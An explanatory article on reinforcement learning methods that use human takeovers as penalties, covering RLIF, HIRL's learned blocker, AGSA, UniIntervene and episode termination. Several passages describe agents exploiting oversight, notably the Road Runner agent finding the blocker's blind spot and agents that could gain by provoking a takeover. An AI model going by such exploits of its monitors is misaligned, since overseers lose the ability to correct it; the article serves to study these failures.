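# Human takeovers as negative reward in reinforcement learning

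## What does it mean to treat a human takeover as a negative reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. When such a program steers a car or a robot arm, a person often watches and takes control if it is about to do something bad. Some training methods give the program a negative reward for what it did just before the takeover, or end the practice run there so that it can receive no more reward.

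The more obvious use of a takeover, copying what the person did, can go wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver in a self-driving car who slams on the brakes right before a collision. A car that learns to copy the driver learns to slam on the brakes right before collisions. It would be much better for the car never to get that close, but the driver did not demonstrate that, because the car was driving at the time. A penalty doesn't demonstrate it either, but it lowers the program's estimate of how good the approach that led to the braking was. The program can then find a better approach by trial and error, such as slowing down earlier.

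### The vocabulary

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a real car to follow its lane on 250 metres of road. The learning program is the agent. At each step it observes a state, here a camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle, and picks an action, here a steering angle and a target speed. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Here the reward was the car's forward speed. This is a task reward because it measures what the designers want done. One attempt at the road is an episode.

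The agent tries to maximise the sum of all the rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, has a small example. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent prefers the quicker route. Penalties reverse this. A −1 hurts less the further off it is, so an agent that cannot escape a takeover gains a little by putting it off. As a rule of thumb, a γ of 1 − 1/T makes the agent look ahead on the order of T steps, which is about 100 steps for 0.99 and 10 for 0.9.

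The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. An agent with an accurate Q-function only has to pick the action with the highest value. It has to estimate the function from experience, though, and the usual tool is the temporal-difference update. After an action a in state s has brought reward r and led to state s′, the agent computes

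Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)]

Here π(s′) is the action that the policy would choose in the new state, and α is a step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which combines one real reward with an estimate of later rewards. Deep Q-networks replace a table of Q-values with a neural network, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they still learn from a temporal-difference target.

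The agent stores every step as a record of s, a, r and s′ in a replay buffer and reuses these records many times. This matters when the records require human attention, since one takeover can contribute to many updates. The buffer also ends up holding actions that the current policy did not choose, which come from its earlier versions, random exploration, and the person's driving after a takeover. Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data that other policies produced. The update above allows it because the formula uses only what followed from action a in state s, regardless of who chose a. The current policy enters only through π(s′).

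### How far back one penalty reaches

Suppose the car keeps its speed for three steps as it approaches a parked lorry, and the safety driver then takes over. The third step gets a reward of −1 and the others get 0. Assume that all Q-values start at zero, α is 1, and nothing after the takeover counts. The first update of the third step sets its value to −1. With γ = 0.99, the second step's value then becomes 0.99 × −1 = −0.99, and the first step's becomes about −0.98. In general, an action k steps before the penalised one gets a value of −γᵏ.

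| Steps before the penalised action | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.90 | −0.35 |
| 50 | −0.61 | −0.005 |
| 100 | −0.37 | −0.00003 |

Each update moves the number back by only one step, so the agent has to replay a takeover many times before the penalty reaches an action 50 steps earlier. (A neural network speeds this up somewhat, because a change in one state's estimate spills over to similar states.)

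Luo and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.99 and Kendall and colleagues with 0.9. Kendall and colleagues ended the episode at a takeover instead of giving a reward of −1, but the discount shrinks lost future rewards in the same way. Fifty steps before a takeover, a penalty of −1 shrinks to about −0.61 with a discount of 0.99 and to about −0.005 with 0.9. The second value is probably much smaller than a neural network's ordinary estimation error. In the robot-arm experiments of Luo and colleagues, an episode lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds, so a takeover at the very end could still affect the first move.

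Some mistakes happen even longer before the takeover. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) blocked an agent's worst moves in Atari games by hand. In *Trial without Error*, they call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a correction at the last moment can avert it. Losing a point in Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the critical error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of −1 shrinks to about −0.05 over 300 steps.

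All these figures assume that the takeover is certain. If the policy would avert it half the time, the value at 50 steps is closer to −0.30. The figures also change as the agent learns. Once the policy has learned to brake on the third step, and braking there keeps the safety driver from stepping in, the second step no longer leads to a takeover, so its value rises back to zero. The penalty remains only on actions from which the policy cannot recover.

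In the braking example, if a hard stop at the last moment satisfies the safety driver, the car receives no penalty and doesn't learn from it to slow down sooner. It learns to keep its distance only if the driver also objects to the close approach, or if the late stop sometimes fails.

### Copying the person instead

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions, is an alternative to the penalty methods. Its simplest form uses recordings of the expert, and small errors compound because one slip takes the agent into states that the expert never visited, where it is likely to slip again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy which errs with probability ε in the expert's own states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. If ε is 1% and T is 100, that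 is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. In the paper's remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), the learner acts, the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the policy is retrained on these labels and all the earlier data. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a slip within a few steps. But people struggle to give good labels for a car that they are not controlling, because they get no feedback from it. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide when to take over, drive without interruption until the car is safe, and hand control back. Only the actions from those recoveries become training labels.

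HG-DAgger trains the policy on what the person does after taking over. The decision to take over determines which data are collected, and Kelly and colleagues also used it to calibrate a measure of the policy's uncertainty, but it doesn't reward or penalize the policy. A takeover penalty instead trains the policy on the decision itself, and doesn't require the person's demonstration.

The person who intervenes is both a judge, who decides when the agent is doing badly, and a driver, who acts after the takeover. HG-DAgger needs a good driver because it uses the person's recoveries as training labels, while a takeover penalty depends mainly on a good judge. One person can be good at judging but poor at driving. Luo and colleagues argue that for many problems it is easier to detect a mistake than to correct it optimally, and their simulated interveners judge with one policy and act with another,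 which may be much worse. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates a gate, which determines when to intervene, from a human policy, which determines how. It also reports that people's corrections of simulated robots were often suboptimal. The Atari experiments required even less driving skill. The overseer had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and supply an action that averted it, but did not need to be good at the game.

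Copying still has the advantage that a label supplies the right action. A −1 only counts against a wrong action, so the agent has to find the right one by trying things, which may lead to more takeovers. Throwing away a skilled driver's demonstration would be wasteful. RLIF keeps the person's actions in the replay buffer with everything else, so the agent can learn from where they led without having to imitate them.

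### Replacing, penalising, ending

When a person takes over, a training system can replace the agent's action with the person's, penalize what the agent did, or end the episode. Most methods combine these.

In human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), introduced by Saunders and colleagues, a person replaces a catastrophic action with a safe one before it takes effect, and the agent receives a penalty for having proposed it. A classifier called the blocker, trained on the person's decisions, later does this in the person's place. Reinforcement learning via intervention feedback (RLIF), introduced by Luo and colleagues, lets the bad action happen, gives it a reward of −1 if the person then steps in, and continues the episode. In the lane-following car, the takeover ends the episode, so it doesn't include the safety driver's manoeuvre to bring the car back to the middle of the lane.

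| Method | Replaces the action | Attaches a penalty | Ends the episode | Task reward present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRL | Yes, before it takes effect | Yes, on the blocked action | No | Yes, the game's own reward |
| RLIF | Optionally, for a few steps | Yes, −1 on the step before the takeover | No | No |
| Termination, as in Kendall and colleagues | Only to reset the car afterwards | No | Yes | Yes, forward speed |

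The methods in the first two rows penalise actions at different stages. HIRL penalises an action that never reached the game, so the agent can learn that a move is bad without anyone suffering the result. In RLIF, the robot has already carried out the penalised action, which is tolerable if it misplaces a peg but much less so if it is a car in traffic.

Other methods combine human interventions with a task reward. HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system that *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds on, stores the human's corrections for off-policy learning and also uses a task reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) adds a takeover penalty to a sparse task reward that gives no signal before the takeover.

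Takeovers have to provide much more information when there is no separate task reward. In HIRL and the lane-following car, they only have to mark what to avoid, because the score or the speed already rewards progress. In RLIF, the takeover penalty is the only reward, so anything the agent learns about the purpose of the task has to come from the pattern of takeovers, the states it learns to avoid as a result, and any demonstrations the designers put into the buffer at the start.

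Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) state the assumption behind this in *LaND*. They trained a sidewalk robot on records of disengagements, the moments when a human monitor switched off the robot's autonomy because it had hit an obstacle or driven into the street or a driveway, or was about to. They argue that if the robot learns to avoid disengagement, it will perform the desired task, and that the learning algorithm needs no description of the task. This is attractive for tasks like unfolding a cloth, one of the RLIF robot tasks, where writing a reward function by hand is very hard.

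A car that never leaves its parking space has no collisions, so its record is perfect unless the safety driver also takes over when it fails to set off. If the driver is distracted and doesn't interrupt bad driving, it looks the same as good driving in the data. A takeover shows that someone objected. When does avoiding objections amount to doing the task well?

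## Can a trained classifier take over the work of blocking and penalising?

A takeover penalty needs somebody to watch the agent, and an agent that learns from images may practise for millions of steps. In HIRL, the Atari method from 2017, a classifier called the blocker replaces the human watcher after a few hours. The blocker then has to stop bad actions and trigger the penalty.

### A program between the agent and the world

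HIRL builds on a scheme from earlier the same year. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) places a "protocol program" between the agent and its environment. The program can change the agent's actions and the states and rewards that the environment returns. It doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the same program works with any learning algorithm.

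Their example is a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer blocks the move, leaves the agent on its square, and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent isn't told that a person stepped in, so its records show only that the move left it on the same square and brought a large negative reward.

On a small grid, the program can store each forbidden move in a table, and the person can leave once the agent has tried them all. That is impossible with camera images, where no two states are exactly the same, so Abel and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a classifier. They expected three difficulties. The person might have to watch for a very long time to collect enough examples. Some dangers, like a fast car approaching an obstacle, have to be blocked well before the accident. The agent's behaviour also changes as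 it learns, so the classifier will face situations that were rare or absent in its training data.

The overseer doesn't have to know the exact value of every action. Suppose its Q-values are wrong by at most β, and it blocks any action it rates more than 2β below its top-rated one. It never blocks the best action, because it can underrate that action by at most β and overrate any other by at most β. By the same reasoning, any action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this bound for the agent's whole future, but their proof covers only a single action. An agent that picked a 4β-worse action at every step could lose 4β/(1 − γ) in total, which is 400β when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

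Their main experiment used a simplified version of Pong called Catcher, with a speed limit for the paddle and a program in place of the human. One agent could not break the limit, while another could but received a large negative reward each time it did. After 400,000 actions, the second agent performed almost as well as the first, but its total return over training was about five times worse. So in this simple game the penalty worked without a block, but the agent broke the limit many times during training.

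### How HIRL trains its blocker

In HIRL, a new agent starts playing a slowed-down game while a person watches every frame. When the person replaces a catastrophic action, a penalty replaces the game's reward for that step. The system stores the state, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. Two of the paper's authors supervised the agent for about 4.5 hours per game.

Saunders and colleagues then paused the game and trained the blocker, a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action and gives a score between 0 and 1. It blocks every action whose score exceeds a threshold. If the blocker misses a catastrophic action, the catastrophe happens, while a false alarm only blocks a harmless move and gives the agent an undeserved penalty. They therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks far too much, and raising it only until the agent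 has enough freedom to learn the game. They checked the result on labelled frames kept out of the training set.

The person then leaves, and the game runs at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours while the blocker does the blocking and penalising. The blocker is never removed, however good the agent becomes.

The blocker only recognises bad actions, so it also needs a rule for what to do instead. In Pong, it always substituted "up". In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent received its penalty and had to choose again, and the action with the lowest risk score was always allowed so the agent could never run out of moves.

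Dying in an Atari game harms nobody, so the authors had to decide what to call a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

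Without any oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The two perfect results were for catastrophes chosen to be easy to recognise. The death rate in Road Runner fell fiftyfold, but 0.0001 deaths per frame is still 100 per million frames, which would make the classifier useless if each death were a real accident.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had never overseen. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs and by one with a different learning algorithm. It even worked on an agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

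### Penalised but not blocked

If a penalty teaches the agent to avoid catastrophes, the blocker should eventually become unnecessary. Saunders and colleagues tested this with a second set of agents. At first a person blocked their catastrophic actions, as in HIRL. Later, these actions went ahead and the agents only received the penalty.

In Pong, the penalty for a catastrophe was 46 points larger than the best score an agent had reached without oversight. In Road Runner, it was 15,000 points larger, so in both games no later gain could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the training code clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe was no larger than an ordinary reward.

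These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them. In all three games, the rate seemed to level off above zero. They also learned more slowly than the HIRL agents and ended with lower scores, so constant blocking did not seem to get in the way of the HIRL agents' learning.

Why would an agent keep doing something that has cost it more than a whole game is worth? One possible reason is chance. The Pong agent used an algorithm called A3C, which assigns a probability to each action and then draws one at random, so a bad action with a small probability will come up now and then. The other candidate is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it had learned because it goes on training on other things. ("Catastrophic" here describes the memory loss and has nothing to do with the catastrophes in the game.)

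To separate the two, the authors counted how often the HIRL agent in Pong *attempted* a catastrophe, which the blocker then prevented. They removed the randomness by having the agent always take the most probable action, and stopped further learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

| Attempts per episode | Learning continues | Learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| Action drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
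| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off the randomness alone raised the rate of attempts from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13. Stopping the learning alone cut the original rate to a quarter, and doing both brought it to zero. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that the network gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

Any method that relies on a takeover penalty removes its own training data, because once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops collecting examples of what happens there. The agent's network keeps changing as the rest of its play improves, and these changes can gradually undo what it learned about the zone, until it tries the zone again and is penalised again. The blocker doesn't have this problem because it is a separate network that is no longer being trained.

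The evidence for forgetting comes from one algorithm, A3C, in one game, so it is less clear how far the result carries over. A3C learns from its latest steps and then discards them. An agent with a replay buffer, such as one trained with RLIF, keeps training on old penalties for as long as they remain in the buffer, so it should forget less. The Space Invaders agent had a buffer of a million steps and still kept causing catastrophes when it wasn't blocked. But its penalty was only −1, and even late in training it chose one action in a hundred at random, which would produce some forbidden shots even if it had forgotten nothing, so those catastrophes may not be due to forgetting.

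Saunders and colleagues trained agents with blocking and penalty, with penalty only, and with neither, but not with blocking only. Their results make a strong case for blocking, but without that comparison we can't tell how much the penalty adds to it.

### The Road Runner exploit

In Road Runner, the agent flees from a coyote and collects points. If it dies at the right moment on Level 1, it has to repeat part of the level, and it earns more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Learning agents were already known to exploit this by dying on purpose. A blocker that stops every death on Level 1 would prevent this.

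The first blocker seemed to work for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Few of the blocker's training images looked like this, and it presumably classified the situation as safe.

When the classifier in HIRL misses a deadly action, the action goes through and the agent receives no penalty, because the penalty depends on the same classifier. The agent receives only the game's reward, which in this case favoured dying. It can learn to exploit these misses without knowing that a blocker exists, because it explores at random and actions that get past the blocker and earn points become more frequent. A longer training run gives it more time to find the classifier's mistakes.

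The researchers needed only 20 minutes to correct wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames, and then they retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 20. Before the correction, HIRL had reduced the death rate by a factor of only 2.5 compared with no oversight. But the repair depended on people noticing the rise in deaths and watching the videos after they had supposedly handed the job over, and on a real road they would have noticed only after accidents had happened.

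### What the labels cost

A person has to watch until the agent has attempted enough catastrophes to train the blocker. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds on average, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds of labelling, or about 4.4 hours.

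The middle number, observations per catastrophe, can make the labelling time impractical. It was only 166 because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was still a catastrophe. If the person had started with an agent like that, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching without a break.

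A blocker takes more hours of human labelling to train when the agent is more careful or learns faster. The penalty also adds to the labelling time. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the person had blocked and penalised its shots at the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it was safe from penalties, and didn't go near the other two for many episodes. Collecting examples from all three barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours of labelling, so some episodes were started in the centre and some on the right.

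In other games, the dangers are far away. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms with ledges to fall from, and an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. At 0.8 seconds per frame, this comes to about two and a half years. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to such games. They suggested, among other things, agents that look for catastrophes early on and a system that calls the person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. Such a system must also avoid misses, since nobody is watching when it fails to call.

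### Overseers that call for help or step in themselves

Later systems have mostly followed the second suggestion, or have also left the correction to a program. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a Q-function to predict when a human would step in and uses it to request help. The method requested help less often than two earlier DAgger variants and matched the expert's actions more closely. Its agent imitates the expert, so the overseer's decisions determine which demonstrations the agent gets.

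Three other systems use reinforcement learning. Xue, An and Yan introduced AGSA (agent-gated shared autonomy) in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (ICLR 2025). Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built UniIntervene for real robot arms, and Lin and colleagues followed it with UniIntervene++ a few months later. Only AGSA penalises the learning agent.

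| Overseer | Steps in when | Who corrects | Penalty for the learning agent | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRL's blocker | The proposed action looks catastrophic | The blocker, by a simple rule | Yes | Yes |
| AGSA's gating agent | Human control promises a better long-term result | A person | Yes, −1 on the step before | No |
| UniIntervene | Progress stalls | A learned recovery policy, with a person in reserve | No | Yes |
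| UniIntervene++ | Assistance has a higher learned value than the agent's own policy | Two automatic controllers, with a person in reserve | No | Yes |

#### AGSA

HIRL's blocker copies the person's decisions, including the bad ones. Xue and colleagues show an example from simulated driving where a classifier of this type called for intervention at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near dangerous spots. They let a gating agent decide when to hand control to the person, who afterwards says whether the handover was justified and whether this stretch of human driving went better than the last one. The gating agent uses these answers to learn two values for each state, one for human control and one for the learning agent's control, and chooses the option with the higher value.

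As in RLIF, the learning agent receives −1 for the step it carried out just before a handover and 0 for its other steps. It doesn't train on the person's actions. The person only brings it back to a state from which it can continue, so a clumsy driver does limited harm.

Xue and colleagues first tested AGSA on three simulated walking robots, with trained policies of varying quality in the role of the human. On a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's score, AGSA averaged 94 on Hopper, 118 on Walker2d and 87 on HalfCheetah, while RLIF averaged 92, 83 and 16. They then replaced AGSA's gating agent with a classifier that imitates intervention decisions, much like HIRL's blocker, and kept the −1 penalty. This version scored 90, 6 and 77. The low Walker2d score shows how much a takeover penalty depends on what decides when to take over. The simulated humans had an advantage over real people because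 their answers came from the true task reward and a value function. The task reward therefore influenced when the penalties came, although the learning agent never saw it.

A fairer test used a driving simulator, with college students in the human role. The students didn't know the simulator, and the experimenters added random delays to their controls. AGSA's final policy completed 40% of its test drives, against 19% for RLIF, and needed people for 7,900 steps instead of 20,000. Its safety cost per test drive, which counts collisions and departures from the road, was higher (5.8 against 3.9), but it also got further, and the two costs are about the same relative to the return earned. A 40% success rate is poor for a driver, and the averages come from only three training runs per method.

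The paper also gives a guarantee that the best policy under the penalties should achieve at least the human's return minus 4ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest error in the reward inferred from people's preferences. With γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 40,000ε. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so with an error of 0.0025 the guaranteed minimum is zero or less, which any policy would meet. The proof also assumes that a policy can avoid every handover.

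#### UniIntervene

UniIntervene addresses a different problem. A robot arm that pokes around next to a socket isn't in danger, but it wastes practice time, and in ordinary human-in-the-loop training a person has to step in and guide it. The system has a value estimate V, trained beforehand on successful and failed attempts, which should rise from 0 to 1 as the robot gets closer to finishing. Over the last eight steps it computes

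R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the change in V that happened i steps ago. If V has been rising by more than 0.005 per step, R is negative. If V has stalled or is falling, R is positive. A network predicts R, and once the prediction reaches zero, the system looks up a similar situation in its memory of past attempts, picks a promising state that followed it, and steers the arm towards a state like that.

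Deng and colleagues write down an objective that subtracts a penalty for every human intervention, but their training algorithm does not penalise the actions that led to the stall. It adds the recovery movements to the replay buffer with everything else, and the agent learns from the task reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, as it would under HIL-SERL.

On five tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the average success rate was 88%, against 81% for HIL-SERL alone. People controlled 14.6% of the training steps, down from 34.3%. Each average comes from 100 test episodes, so the seven-point difference could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues later ran both methods on a partly different set of tasks, and both averaged 83.67%. People still controlled fewer of the training steps, 18.84% against 54.03% for HIL-SERL alone.

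#### UniIntervene++

Lin and colleagues criticise UniIntervene for freezing its overseer before training starts. An agent needs a lot of help at first and less later, so an overseer that doesn't adapt may keep helping when the agent should be practising. UniIntervene++ therefore trains a scheduler alongside the agent. The scheduler chooses among the agent's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program called CodePolicy that builds movements from estimated object positions.

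The scheduler, which oversees the agent, earns the task reward minus a penalty for each call to one of the two helpers and a further penalty for how long the call lasts, so it loses reward by correcting the agent without need. The agent's training objective is the same as in HIL-SERL, so the agent is not penalised for being corrected.

The average success rate was 89.67%. People controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, but people and the helpers together controlled 56.04%. Without CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both of the tasks where the authors tried this, because the agent hardly ever reached a success it could learn from. The low figure for human control therefore depends on having a suitable program for the task.

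So much assistance can also hide what the agent can do alone. The scheduler therefore reserves periods of training in which neither helper may step in, and lengthens them when the agent keeps up with the demonstration. On a ring-moving task, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. HIRL's blocker had no schedule for withdrawing, and the behaviour of the unblocked agents suggests that one would not have worked.

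## What does an agent learn when a takeover ends the episode?

When HIRL's blocker stops an action, the agent loses that action and the episode continues. In the lane-following car of Kendall and colleagues, a takeover ended the training episode and brought no penalty. It still reduced the car's total reward, because the car could earn no more in that episode. How much an agent loses depends on the rewards that would have followed. It loses nothing if they would have added up to zero, and it gains if the total would have been negative.

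### The missing future

Termination adds one factor to the target of the temporal-difference update:

target = r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′))

The flag d is 1 if the episode ended on this step and 0 otherwise. When d is 1, the second term is 0, so the target is r. This has the same effect as sending the agent to a state it can never leave, where every action earns 0.

Whether 0 is a bad outcome depends on what the agent would otherwise receive. If it would receive a reward of +1 at every step forever, then with γ = 0.99 its discounted return would be 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

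| Reward per step | Value of going on for ever | Value if a takeover ends the episode now | Effect of the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 1 | Loses 99 |
| −1 | −100 | −1 | Saves 99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The takeover removes future rewards worth 100 or −100 in total. Those rewards would have started one step later, so the agent multiplies their value by the discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effect of magnitude 99. The effect is smaller when the task has fewer steps left.

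An agent that earns +1 per step learns to avoid takeovers even without a penalty. If it earns 0 per step, it learns nothing from a takeover, because every action has value 0 whether or not it leads to one. A designer who has no task reward must therefore add a penalty.

A reward of −1 per step is a common way to make an agent hurry, but when a takeover ends the episode, it also gives the agent a reason to provoke one. A robot arm that loses 1 for every step until the peg is in the hole can end its losses by inserting the peg or by alarming the operator into pressing the stop button, and the second may be much easier to learn.

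How large must a penalty P be to remove this gain? Say the agent would need n more steps after the current one. A takeover now is worth −1 − P. Going on is worth −1 − γ(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), so the agent has nothing to gain from the takeover if

P ≥ γ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

| Steps still needed | Smallest sufficient penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18.0 |
| 50 | 39.1 |
| 200 | 85.7 |
| No end in sight | 99 |

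A penalty of 1, as in RLIF, would be much too small here. The n in the formula is the number of steps the agent itself expects to need. An expert might insert the peg in 20 steps, but an untrained agent hardly ever inserts it, so the agent's estimate of its future reward falls towards −100, and a penalty of 99 may be needed to keep it from seeking a takeover. Alternatively, the episode can continue after the takeover, so that the agent keeps losing 1 per step and gains nothing from the takeover.

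Ending the episode at a takeover also makes it risky to add a constant to every reward, which is normally harmless. In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues replace RLIF's rewards of 0 and −1 with 1 and 0. RLIF's episodes continue after a takeover, so in an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99, this adds 100 to the value of every policy and doesn't change which one is best. If takeovers ended the episode and someone subtracted 1 instead, an ordinary step would earn −1 and a step that leads to a takeover would earn −2. An immediate takeover would then be worth −2 and avoiding takeovers forever would be worth −100, so the agent would do better by causing a takeover at once.

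Adding 1 to every reward is safe even when a takeover ends the episode. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent earns +1 for k steps and then 0 on the step that triggers the takeover. Its total discounted reward is 100(1 − γᵏ), or 100 − 100γᵏ. Apart from the constant 100, this is the same as giving a penalty of 100 on the last step and no other reward. So with a constant positive reward, ending the episode acts as a takeover penalty whose size depends on the discount factor.

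### Fifteen minutes of driving

The lane-following car's reward at each step was its forward speed, so its undiscounted total was roughly the distance it drove before the takeover. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving at a steady speed forever is worth only ten times the reward for a single step, so the car lost about nine steps' worth of reward when a takeover ended the episode. Driving faster earned more reward, but the system also ended the episode if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

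In training, the computer added random noise to the policy's steering and speed so the car would try different things. The safety driver waited until the car had left its lane and could not recover, then took over and returned it to the lane, which took about ten seconds. Meanwhile, the computer ran 250 updates on the stored records, which took about 25 seconds.

| Policy | Practice episodes | Practice distance | Practice time | Takeovers in the test on the 250 m road |
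|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | None | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | None | None | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

The best policy drove the whole road after training over a distance shorter than the road itself. Driving straight at constant speed failed 11 times, so the car did have to learn to steer. But these are the best results for each version of the method, on one private road, after Kendall and colleagues had tuned the settings in a simulator. Ending the episode at a takeover and rewarding speed can therefore be enough for an easy task, but they didn't test an explicit takeover penalty, so we don't know which works better.

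A driver may also take over for reasons unrelated to bad driving, such as someone else wanting to use the road. The agent would then lower its value estimates for good actions. Kendall and colleagues gave the driver an "undo" command, which deleted the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. *DRARL* (2025) automates a similar sorting of autonomous driving records. It separates "casual" disengagements, where everything around the car behaved as expected, from those where something unexpected happened, such as another vehicle cutting in.

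Kendall and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. A car that only has to cover distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in the UK. Takeovers also become rarer as the car improves, so it has less to learn from. Later systems have managed longer training runs despite the second problem. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle needed frequent takeovers in its first 10,000 steps and completed its route without any by step 80,000.

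### Predicting the disengagement

LaND, the system Kahn and colleagues built for a sidewalk robot, learns to predict disengagements and then plans actions to avoid them, rather than adding a penalty to a Q-function. The robot had no reward for speed, so ending its episodes would have taught it nothing.

A neural network receives the current camera image and a sequence of future steering commands. For each command, it predicts the probability that the human monitor will have disengaged the robot by then. At every step, the robot compares thousands of possible sequences, picks the one with the lowest sum of probabilities, and carries out only its first command.

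The network has to predict a fixed number of steps ahead, but a recording stops being useful at the disengagement. Kahn and colleagues fill in the missing steps with random commands and label each of those steps "disengaged". This treats the end of the episode as a state that the robot cannot leave, with a penalty of 1 per step instead of 0. If the plan covers ten steps, a disengagement at the third step gives a total penalty of 8, and one at the ninth gives 2. The robot therefore prefers plans without a disengagement, and otherwise plans in which it happens later.

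The data covered 17.4 km and took six hours to collect, with 1,926 disengagements, or one every nine metres. The test took place on 2.3 km of sidewalks that were not in the data.

| Method | Average distance before a disengagement |
|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m |
| Imitation of the good stretches | 13.4 m |
| Reimplementation of Kendall and colleagues | 2.0 m |

A third of LaND's runs went further than 50 metres, and none of the runs with the other two methods did. The margin over imitation is large enough to take seriously, but the 2.0-metre result is weak evidence about the original lane-following car. The car's code was unpublished, so Kahn and colleagues rebuilt the method and replaced its speed reward with −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. They also trained it on the fixed dataset, whereas the original car learned from its own new mistakes after each episode.

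LaND also improved with further training. On another 1.3 km of sidewalk, it averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements. After training on the data from that run, it averaged 218.3 metres on the same stretch. Disengagements fell from about thirteen to six, though the second run covered sidewalks that were already in its training data.

The network controls only the robot's change of heading, and forward motion is built in, so the robot can't avoid disengagements by standing still. The built-in motion therefore supplies part of the task that the disengagements leave out.

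### Stopping outside known territory

Termination can also save practice time. An agent that has fallen over or wandered into the wrong room may spend the rest of the episode learning about situations it should never be in. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) analyses an emergency stop that ends the episode whenever the agent leaves a set of known states. A supervisor can trigger the stop, or a program can do it using recordings of the states that an expert visits. The agent gets a task reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and nothing after a stop.

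They split the reward that the agent misses out on, compared with the best possible policy, into two parts:

total loss ≤ episodes × (best policy without stops − best policy with stops) + loss while learning

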